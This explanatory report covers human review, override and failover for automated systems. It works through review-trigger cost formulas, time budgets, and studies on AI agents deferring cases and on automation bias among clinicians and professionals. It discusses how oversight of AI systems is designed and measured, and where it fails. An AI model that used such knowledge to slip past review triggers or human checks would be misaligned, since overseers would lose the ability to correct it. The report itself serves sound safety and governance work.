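# Human Override and Failover for Automated Systems: When Human Review Should Be Mandatory and How It Is Proved to Work

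## What human review, override and failover mean

Human override and failover let a person or a simpler machine take over when an automated system makes a mistake or stops working. Industrial plants have relied on them for decades. Banks, insurers, carmakers and software companies now need them too, because their systems also act without waiting for a person.

The UK Post Office shows what can happen when nobody steps in to correct an automated system. Errors in its branch accounting software made it look as if the sub-postmasters who ran the branches had taken money. Hundreds of apparent thefts could have led someone to ask whether the software was wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts how people instead accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted as a result.

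### The basic terms

A bank might use software to approve or refuse transfers. If the software needs a clerk's approval before any money moves, the clerk is a *human-in-the-loop*. If the software sends the money by itself while the clerk watches and can step in, the clerk is a *human-on-the-loop*. Few banks could pay a clerk to check every transfer, so the bank sets a *review trigger*, a rule that sends some of them to a person, such as any transfer above £10,000 to a new account. Where to set the trigger depends largely on the cost of errors compared with the cost of reviews. The clerk *overrides* the software by reversing, blocking or replacing its decision.

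*Failover* takes control away from automation that is no longer fit to have it, perhaps because it has crashed or lost its data. A person or a simpler controller takes over, or the system enters a *safe state*, a condition it can stay in when nobody can control it properly. The safe state might be holding all transfers at the bank, closing a valve on a pipeline or bringing a car to a full stop. A *kill switch* stops an automated system at once but doesn't correct anything the system has already done. If the software has sent four hundred bad payments by the time somebody presses the switch, the bank still has to try to recover them.

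A backup that shares parts with the main system can fail along with it. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes one such failure at a unit that captures fuel vapour during tanker loading. The overfill protection depended on the same control system that ran the unit. When the control system failed, the protection failed too, the valves stayed open, and liquid flowed through and out of the unit.

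Safe states also depend on assumptions about who is nearby. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions. That works if someone is there to notice a problem. Even with unchanged software, the safe state may no longer be safe if the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

### Control and oversight

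Manheim and Homewood try to distinguish "control" from "oversight", which people writing about AI often use interchangeably. They start from research on company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who concluded in 2017 that control combines observation with the power to act directly, while oversight means observing indirectly, whether or not anyone then intervenes. Manheim and Homewood add timing to this distinction. They define control as operational and happening before or during use, as with a programmed limit or a clerk who has to approve. Oversight happens after the fact or through policy and governance, as with an audit of past decisions, an appeal, or a rule about who is liable for harm. Oversight can still help to prevent harm, but only by triggering a control, so an alert about strange behaviour is useless to someone who can't stop it.

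The line between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood class the human-on-the-loop as "active oversight", even though that person works in real time, which their own definition assigns to control. They also describe a factory line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system if "the system" means only the machines, but is a control inside it if the system includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided it states clearly which method it is using and what the method is for.

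Laws that blur the two are hard to test. The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a safeguard, and Manheim and Homewood object that its supporters assert the effectiveness of oversight without evidence and without clearly defining what it requires. Standards bodies then have to supply the definition. (The Act does list some powers that an overseer should have, stopping the system among them, but it sets no measure of how well or how fast anyone must use them.)

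A lender that uses credit-scoring software could show an inspector either a committee that reads a quarterly report or a loan officer who can reject any score before it takes effect. Both are commonly called human oversight, but only the loan officer could have stopped a particular wrongful refusal. The inspector would need different evidence for each, such as minutes and audit findings for the committee, and timings and rejection rates for the officer. Without knowing which arrangement the law requires, the inspector has no grounds for failing either.

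Having a person in the loop also guarantees little. Manheim and Homewood point to jobs in which someone approves a result that the computer has already determined, in a process whose builders never planned for the person to disagree. They want developers to argue, for each risk, that the person can deal with it.

### The time condition

A human fallback works only if the person can finish in time. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Four steps have to fit inside it:

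time to detect + time to notify + time to understand + time to act < time budget

An instrument has to detect the fault. A person then has to learn of it, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. Finally, the action has to take effect.

Filling a fuel tank is a good example of a slow process. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres. It fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by up to 4 centimetres a minute. An alarm alerts the operator at 19.72 metres. An automatic trip shuts off the flow at 19.92 metres, which leaves two minutes for the flow to stop before the fuel reaches the top. The operator therefore has five minutes between the alarm and the trip.

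As an illustration, the sensor might take 10 seconds to register the level, the operator 30 seconds to notice the alarm and two minutes to work out which transfer has overrun, and closing a valve from the control room another minute. The total is 3 minutes 40 seconds, which meets the condition. If the only valve is a handwheel ten minutes' walk away, the total becomes 12 minutes 40 seconds, which is too long. The designer can still give the operator more time by setting the alarm lower. Thirteen minutes of filling raises the level by 52 centimetres, so an alarm about half a metre below the trip would give the operator long enough, but the company could not use that half metre of tank.

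These estimates tend to be too short. The Leadership Group recommends walking through the task with operators, then adding time for uncertainty, hesitation and poor communication, because a walk-through gives only the minimum. It notes that operators may hesitate to shut something down if they expect to be criticized for it later. It also says a site has to assume that an ordinary alarm that depends on an operator's response will fail at least one time in ten, which is a good reason to keep the automatic trip even where the operator has plenty of time.

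*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of the pressurised water reactor, where some failures develop within a few seconds. If an operator has five seconds to respond, and the instruments, hearing the alarm and pressing a button take one second each, two seconds remain to tell a real fault from a broken sensor and choose the right response. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Two seconds is far too short to gain that understanding. Unlike with the tank, the designer cannot move the alarm earlier, because these failures give no earlier sign to detect.

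A fast process therefore needs an automatic route to a safe state. Bainbridge argued that engineers should provide a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People choose the limits beforehand and check afterwards that the shutdown worked. For processes between the extremes of fast and slow, she allowed for well-drilled manual responses that "buy time". These matter most when shutting down is not an option, as with an aircraft in flight.

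The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal test for the time condition. Under its *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016), a plant that wants to count on a manual action must show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. If the margin is thin (the guidance gives less than 30 minutes as an example), NRC staff review the action more closely. The plant then times its crews on a full simulator, and every crew must finish within the time available, margin included. If no manual strategy succeeds, the plant should consider automation.

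### What automation does to the person behind it

Speed is only part of the difficulty. Bainbridge's main argument was that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These include the rare, abnormal cases, which are the hardest, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

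A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots, corrects and makes it oscillate. Manual skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner when they have to take over. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that point, so the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often.

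People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also compensate for a growing fault until the fault is beyond control, leaving no time to respond by the time anyone knows there is a problem. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to judge which decisions to accept is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

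Her remedies were a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. This need for practice leads to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the same argument to the remedies and suggests that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are supposed to reduce.

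Bainbridge was reasoning from other people's studies of process plants and cockpits, and her point about lost practice applies best where takeovers are rare. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced. A clerk who reviews two hundred insurance claims a day also gets plenty of practice, but has a different weakness.

That weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's incorrect directions, which is roughly what happened at the Post Office. They find that a poor interface can mislead even airline pilots, so training does not reliably prevent the bias. They also discuss a case where the reverse bias, distrust of the automation, caused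 harm, so a reviewer who constantly overrides the machine is not necessarily a good reviewer. How often reviewers miss machine errors has to be measured by experiment.

Reviewers also need some independent way of reaching the right answer. The Process Safety Leadership Group says that when one worker checks another, the site should claim no reduction in risk from the check unless there is a good reason why the checker would spot what the first person missed. The same reasoning seems to hold for a reviewer who sees the machine's score but none of the facts behind it.

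### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors assess a safeguard's *design effectiveness* and *operating effectiveness* separately. Design effectiveness is whether the safeguard would work if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether it worked in the deployed system over a period of time.

Suppose the bank's written override procedure requires a clerk to review a blocked transfer within an hour of a customer disputing it, and allows the clerk to release the money. An auditor can judge the design by reading the procedure and trying it out, checking whether the clerk has the authority to release the money, whether the screen shows what the clerk needs to know, and whether an hour is soon enough. To learn whether clerks follow the procedure in practice, the auditor also needs records of real disputes, say 300 over six months, showing when each one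 reached a clerk, what the clerk decided and whether the money moved. If the typical dispute waited nine hours, the control failed, even if the procedure was well designed.

A record with no overrides is harder to interpret. The software may have been right every time, the clerks may agree with everything, or the release button may be broken. The auditor cannot tell which without giving the clerks a known error to review.

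On 11 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed, and the fuel exploded and burned. The tank had a gauge, alarms and a high-level switch, but they did not prevent the overflow. According to a chart of the causes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks, the alarm levels were effectively disabled, and the switch was in the wrong position. The switch's design also made it unsuitable as an independent safeguard, which the company that installed and maintained it did not understand. An inventory of the depot's equipment would have revealed almost none of these problems. During the investigation, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other depots with similar switches to check them immediately, because the switches depended on correct installation and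 testing.

The NRC asks for both kinds of evidence, though not under these names. The plant analyses the action on paper and times its crews performing it on the simulator. It must then keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the action, because changes to equipment, procedures or training can invalidate the earlier results.

For systems with no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers see 40% of a system's errors, notice half of those and fix 90% of the ones they notice, they correct 18% of all errors. Coverage must be the share of errors that reach a reviewer, which may differ a great deal from the share of all decisions that do, depending on how well the review trigger picks out wrong decisions.

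### Three questions for any system

Anyone examining a human fallback can ask what calls the human in, how control passes, and what proves that the fallback works. A review trigger or an alarm calls the human in, and it should cover problems that the automation does not detect. How control passes depends on the time available, the state of the person who receives control, and the safe state the system enters if nobody does. Proof requires evidence of how the fallback operates as well as how it is designed. The same questions apply to a chemical plant, a car, a trading system, an insurer's claims department and a software agent with access to a live database, although the time available may range from milliseconds to weeks.

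## Setting a review trigger by expected cost

If a review trigger sends people too many decisions, the company pays for checks that find nothing and tires its reviewers. If it sends too few, expensive errors get through. Designers can set the trigger by comparing each case's expected cost with and without review. They multiply each possible loss by its probability, add the cost of the reviewer's time if a person checks the case, and send it to a person only if review lowers the total.

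### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. The system should hand over a case when the expected cost of deciding it exceeds the cost of handing it over. If p is the chance that the automated decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of a review, a person should review the case when

pL > c, which is the same as p > c/L

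Suppose a company uses software to approve suppliers' invoices, and a human review costs $12. If paying a wrong invoice would lose the company $5,000, a review is worthwhile once the chance of error passes 0.24%. If the loss would be $200, the threshold is 6%. So if the software estimates a 1% chance of error for both invoices, it should pay the one that risks $200 and refer the one that risks $5,000 for review.

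### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

The rule in this form assumes that the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers miss some errors and overturn some correct decisions. Let m be the share of errors the reviewer misses, w the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns, and K the loss from each such overturn.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays for the review, still loses L on the errors the reviewer misses, and loses K on the good decisions the reviewer spoils:

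c + pmL + (1 − p)wK

A review pays when this total is smaller than pL, which rearranges to

p(1 − m)L > c + (1 − p)wK

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs, including the damage it does. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (c + wK) / ((1 − m)L + wK)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's reviewers miss 30% of errors and wrongly block 2% of good invoices, and that each blocked invoice costs $200 in late fees and phone calls. The threshold is then 16/3,504, or about 0.46%, for a $5,000 loss and 16/144, or about 11%, for a $200 loss. Both are nearly double what Chow's rule gives with a perfect reviewer.

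If reviewers miss 90% of errors, the threshold for the $5,000 loss rises to about 3.2%, seven times the threshold when they miss 30%. For a $5,000 invoice with a 2% chance of error, a reviewer who misses 30% of errors saves the company an average of $54 by checking it, while one who misses 90% loses the company $6. A company that guesses its reviewers' miss rate can therefore lose money on reviews, so it needs to measure the rate, for instance with seeded tests, which secretly place known errors in the reviewers' work.

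### Why one threshold cannot fit unequal errors

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied this kind of rule to river temperatures that affect salmon. Water above 18°C can harm several salmon species. Their model used weather and river-flow readings to judge whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, Oregon, was above 18°C on a given day between August and November. They trained it on 1,086 days before 2011, used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 to help estimate when it would be wrong, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. It was right on 92.7% of the test days.

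They set the cost of reviewing one day's prediction at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. The ratio is illustrative, since they did not measure river managers' losses. For each day they compared the expected cost of accepting the prediction with that of a review, including the reviewer's mistakes. This is the formula above with m and w equal, because they used a single accuracy figure for the reviewer.

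The cost of an error, L, depends on what the model predicted. If it predicted a safe day, the only possible error is a missed warm day, so L is 100 and, with a perfect reviewer, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1%. If it predicted a warm day, the only possible error is a false alarm, so L is 3 and the threshold rises to 33.3%. Using the higher threshold for every prediction would let through "safe" days with a one-in-four chance of harming fish, while using the lower one would send reviewers many warnings that would do little harm if wrong.

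A fallible reviewer pushes the two thresholds further apart. By the same formula, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time raises the threshold for safe predictions only to 1.2%, but raises the threshold for warm predictions to 76%, because overturning a correct warning costs 100 and correcting a false one saves 3. The model predicts a warm day only when it puts the probability above one half, so if its probabilities are accurate, every warning is less than 50% likely to be wrong. That is below the 76% threshold, so this reviewer should not review warnings.

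With a perfect simulated reviewer, the policies compared as follows on the test days. The first cost is calculated from a saving that Yu and colleagues report.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every prediction | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Predict "warm" at a lower probability, no review | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule, using the model's own confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| EcoTrust, a separate model that estimates the chance of error | 44.0% | 0.567 |
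| An earlier hand-built rule | 74.8% | 1.244 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

Most of the saving came without human review, from making the model predict a warm day more readily, which cut the cost from about 2.6 to 0.596. A designer should therefore improve the automatic decision first and then assess what review adds, because almost any review policy looks good compared with the unimproved model.

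The hand-built rule sent 93.2% of the model's errors to a reviewer but still cost more than reviewing every day. Its cost implies that nearly all the errors it let through were missed warm days, which cost 100 each. A vendor who advertises the share of errors caught therefore leaves out the number that matters, the rule's overall cost.

Yu and colleagues' system, EcoTrust, estimated the chance of error from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day's readings were. It ranked the days by risk slightly better than the model's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance), but it cost more than Chow's rule. Its threshold for safe predictions was a 1% chance of error, and it had to learn to recognize that level of risk from 1,195 days containing about 98 errors.

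They also worked out that a reviewer makes the decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases referred, which here meant more than 93.05% of the time. In simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

### Fixed review budgets

The thresholds so far assume a reviewer is always free. If a team can check only 200 cases a day, it should rank the cases by the expected saving from a review and take the top 200, ignoring any with a negative saving. Ranking by the chance of error gives a different order. With the reviewer who misses 30% of errors, the expected saving is $54 for an invoice with a 2% chance of losing $5,000 and $27 for one with a 30% chance of losing $200, so the first invoice should be reviewed first even though it is far less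 likely to be wrong.

Yu and colleagues proved that each additional review in such a ranking saves no more than the one before, if the savings are estimated correctly. A limit on reviews therefore has the same effect as a higher price per review. If the company has only enough reviewers for cases worth at least $40 each, its threshold for a $5,000 loss rises from 0.46% to about 1.6%.

Unlike a limit, a quota makes staff review a fixed share of cases, including some where the check costs more than it saves. When Yu and colleagues forced every method to review the same share of days, no method was best at every share. A model trained on the raw readings was best when staff reviewed 5–10% of days, Chow's rule at 15–20%, and a simple confidence ranking at 30–50%.

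A budget is also hard to hit exactly. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Wayfair that decides which product images can appear first in a listing and refers doubtful ones to people. The researchers tuned it to refer fewer than 20% of one set of images, but it referred 21.7% of a new set, so a review team with no spare capacity would have fallen behind.

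### Wrong probabilities and unfamiliar data

Chow's rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so the probability has to be accurate. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 1% of the decisions to which it assigns a 1% chance of error should be wrong. A badly calibrated model can still rank cases well. If it estimates every risk at a tenth of its true size, the order is right, but far too few cases pass the review threshold.

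Yu and colleagues tested this with a deliberately overconfident model. Chow's rule then cost 1.478 a day, more than reviewing everything, while EcoTrust, which had learned from the model's past errors, cost 0.566. The result was much less clear on 13 ordinary models, where EcoTrust beat Chow's rule on six. A simpler method that learned from the same past errors, but used only the model's confidence and prediction, did about as well as the six-signal version on the 12 models where they compared the two. The benefit seems to come mostly from correcting the probabilities against known outcomes, which takes little work if a company keeps records of its outcomes.

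Corrected probabilities become inaccurate when the data change. Yu and colleagues applied the Columbia River model to ten other river stations without retraining it, and it was wrong on 33.6–82.8% of days. Chow's rule referred only 8.2–35.6% of days for review, because the model still assigned high probabilities to its predictions, and the rule was never the policy with the lowest cost.

As a safeguard against this, EcoTrust measured how far each day's readings lay from the training data and, beyond a set distance, treated the chance of error as at least one half. The safeguard flagged every day at all ten stations, so EcoTrust sent every day for review, at a cost of 1 a day. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with perfect reviewers and no limit on their number. When reviewers were right 95% of the time and could review only half the days, the cost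 was 1.773 with EcoTrust, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review.

The safeguard is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it can't identify which of the flagged days the model will get wrong. It also misses changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a new dam upstream released colder water while the weather and flow looked the same as before, the safeguard would not trigger.

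All the reviewers in this study were simulated and made mistakes at the same rate on easy and hard days. The task was also simple, since a model that used only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the model under review. The threshold arithmetic applies to other systems, but the ranking of methods may not.

### Starting from coverage or reliability instead

*Conformal prediction* sets the trigger by how often the software's list of possible answers must include the right one. For each case, the software lists every answer it cannot rule out. The designer chooses an allowed error rate, say 10%, and uses past cases with known answers to work out how long the lists must be to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. The software acts when the list has exactly one answer, and a person decides when it has both possible answers or neither.

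*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and truck failures. The usual version met its 90% target overall but covered only 30.5% of the rare, expensive cases on average, because a method can reach 90% by doing well on the common ones. Setting the lists separately for rare and common cases raised this to 92.2%. With boosted-tree models, coverage of truck air-pressure system failures rose from 0.8% to 89.8%. The system referred 34.1% of the truck cases to technicians and cut the expected cost by 65.3% compared with the best automatic threshold.

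Singh and colleagues account for costs afterwards by calculating a *break-even review cost*, the most a company could pay per review before the reviews stopped saving money. It is the reduction in losses from errors divided by the share of cases reviewed. With a false alarm costing 1, the break-even cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. The savings lasted as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. But the break-even cost is an average over all the referred cases, so a company paying less than that may still be reviewing many cases that aren't worth it.

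Their cost figures also need care. With a miss costing 10 and a review 0.5, they report an average cost of 0.313, against 0.510 for the best automatic threshold. Elsewhere they report 0.340 for the same threshold and 0.021 for a version of their method that refers 71.9% of cases to reviewers. The 0.021 figure is possible only if reviews cost almost nothing, because at 0.5 each those reviews alone would add 0.36 to the average cost, more than the automatic threshold's 0.340. The finding about rare cases is more reliable because it does not depend on the cost of a review.

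A company may instead start from the reliability it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined how many cases an AI agent must send to a person for the two together to reach a target reliability. The task was auditing hospital records, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen agents each audited 750 cases and stated their confidence. For each agent, Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a person would review the audit, then tested that threshold on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the combined reliability reached the target.

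GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would not have known that GPT-5.4 would send reviewers about a third more cases.

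Two other agents failed. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no usable threshold met the requirement unless a person reviewed every case.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. The results depend heavily on that assumption. Across all 16 agents and 31 targets, the average share of cases under review was 53.0%, and it rose to 76.3% when they assumed 80% accuracy instead. At the 76% target, the lower assumption raised GPT-5.4's share to 68.8% and Sonnet 5's to 41.6%.

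The target also counts every error equally. An organisation could meet it by getting the trivial cases right while missing all the kidney injuries, unless it added a separate limit on serious losses, which the method allows. Chow's rule, by contrast, assigns a cost to each error but doesn't guarantee any particular level of reliability. It seems sensible to use the cost formula to choose which cases to refer, and a held-out test like this one to check how well that choice works.

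### Where the calculation breaks down

An agent's stated confidence can be a poor guide to p, the chance that its answer is wrong. In the hospital audits, agents that answered "medically ambiguous" stated 79.7% confidence on average but were right only 33.6% of the time. Relying on their confidence would put p at about 20% when it was really about 66%, and the formula would give a badly wrong answer. The value of p also depends on what counts as an error. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict reached by a faulty process as a failure, the average share of cases under review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. A company that checks only the cases its trigger selects never learns how often the others are wrong, so it also has to review a random sample of those.

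**Rare catastrophic losses.** A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $500 million has an expected cost of $5,000. A company worth $50 million should not treat it like an ordinary $5,000 risk, because one such loss would bankrupt it before its costs could average out. One alternative, which Chatrath and colleagues include as an option, is to limit the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes (*conditional value at risk*). But the worst 1% of their 375 test cases is only about four cases. They recommend reporting insufficient evidence when the data cannot support an estimate, which will usually be the case for catastrophes.

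**Correlated errors.** The formula uses the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, which can be much higher than the reviewer's ordinary error rate. The Wayfair system's two automatic annotators were the same model with and without extra reasoning. The quick version was wrong on 32.0% of images and the reasoning version on 30.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 9.8% of images, but both were wrong on 20.9%. The reasoning version therefore failed on about 65% of the images that the quick version got wrong. Anyone using it as a checker would get more than twice as many misses as its 30.7% error rate suggests.

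Human reviewers may also struggle with the cases the machine finds difficult. Lyu and colleagues found that the two versions failed together mostly on judgements such as whether the product was the picture's main focus, and that people also disagreed about some of these. They counted every image a person reviewed as correct, so the system's 82.8% accuracy does not account for human mistakes. Independent evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, should lower m.

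The cost of delaying a decision belongs in c. If each held invoice costs the company $30 in lost discounts, the threshold for a $5,000 loss rises from 0.46% to about 1.3%. In a fast process, a review that ends after the time budget prevents nothing, so m is 1 and the review is not worth doing at any value of p.

**Full queues.** Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions an hour and refers 10% of them, and each review takes six minutes. Ten reviewers can handle 100 an hour, with no slack. Referrals arrive unevenly, so the queue would keep growing. Singh and colleagues say a queue is stable when referrals arrive more slowly than reviewers can clear them. They suggest allowing the software a higher error rate when the queue fills, which shortens the queue but lets more errors through. They warn that tired reviewers make more mistakes, so a busy day can raise both the cost of waiting and m.

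**Losses borne by other people.** The company that pays for the review often isn't the one that suffers from the error. Suppose a wrong decision costs a customer $5,000 and the company $300 in complaint handling. With the same reviewer as before, the company's own threshold is about 7.5%, but counting the customer's loss lowers it to 0.46%. When the chance of error is between the two, the company saves money by skipping a review that would be worth having. Better estimates of p would not help, because the company is using the wrong L. Liability, a contract or regulation has to make the company count the customer's loss.

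### Fixed triggers

Many organisations use fixed triggers instead of calculating expected cost. They require a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, every irreversible action, or every decision that affects a legal right. The usual objection is that fixed triggers flood reviewers with cases that are almost all fine.

A value cap is the cost formula with the same p for every case. If the software gets 0.5% of invoices wrong regardless of size, the reviewer who misses 30% of errors should check those with more than about $4,600 at stake. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the cap should be about $22,900. Caps are crude because they treat regular and unknown suppliers alike, and people can avoid them by splitting a payment in two unless the company adds related payments together. But a cap does not depend on the software's confidence, so it still stops a payment above the cap when the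 software is wrong but reports high confidence, an error that a confidence-based trigger would miss.

The case for a fixed trigger is stronger for irreversible actions. Suppose that a mistaken deletion would lose $20 million. Even if a careful review cost $1,200 rather than $12, it would be worth the money whenever the chance of error was above roughly 1 in 11,600. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower than that, the company would need about 35,000 comparable deletions without an error. Few companies have such a record, and a software update would make it out of date. Without that evidence, a model's estimate of the risk of a particular deletion is a poor reason to skip the review.

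Where the law entitles someone to a human decision, as some laws do for health insurance denials, a person must review the case even if the review would cost more than it saves. Expected cost can still help decide how many reviewers to employ and which cases they should see first.

There is little evidence on whether fixed review rules flood reviewers with cases, and the one direct comparison goes against that objection. Chatrath and colleagues compared their confidence threshold with a policy that also sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, however confident the agent was. Averaged over all agents and reliability targets, the combined policy sent 48.9% of cases to review, against 53.0% for confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time and definite ones 75.7%, so the category carried information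 that the agents' confidence did not fully capture. However, 10 of the 16 agents needed more review with the fixed rule to reach 80% reliability. Chatrath and colleagues also object that the rule sets a minimum amount of review for each agent and would give no sign if indeterminate verdicts became reliable. Errors were common in this category, so the result doesn't show how a cap on payments would perform if nearly all large payments were correct.

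Flooding is still a danger because it makes the useful reviews less effective too. In the invoice example, a reviewer whose miss rate rises from 30% to 90% under a heavy load is no longer worth paying to check even the $5,000 invoice with a 2% chance of error. Software agents that ask for approval at every step create the same risk. This is a good reason to keep a fixed category narrow. A rule requiring review of "any change to data" will fill the queue, while one for "deleting data that has no backup" might produce three cases a week.

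If even the narrow category produces more cases than people can check properly, the company can hire more reviewers, slow the automation to the reviewers' pace, or make the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for 30 days. Making the action reversible reduces L and may move the action out of the fixed category. If the company instead drops the trigger because the queue is full, L stays the same and the cases are no longer reviewed.

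## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Whether a review is worth doing depends heavily on m, the share of machine errors that the reviewer misses. Researchers estimate m by giving people machine advice that contains known errors and measuring how often they follow the wrong advice. The results vary widely by task, and even very experienced professionals can get most cases wrong when the machine's advice is wrong.

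### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

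These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If physicians in that group did as well on the sound half as the other group did, their first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those physicians may never have seen the errors. Every physician in the trial had access to the model, so the results cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

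A 2023 experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each image looked and showed them a suggested rating from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

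People may defer to advice from any source, not only from machines. Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice, all of it written by people, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of its label. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's decision may therefore defer to it.

Reviewers did much better in a trial of AMIE, a language model that helped general cardiologists assess complex cases. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that they identified most hallucinations and that combining doctor and model led to fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex or adding a feature that the heart scan did not mention. A doctor can check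 such claims against the patient's file in seconds, but checking a suggested diagnosis can mean working through the whole case. The 6.5% figure excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would correct a system after learning that it discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 chose unaided, 474 had recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a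 lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic one. Those who chose without a model favoured women. This preference disappeared among participants who used the fair model, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

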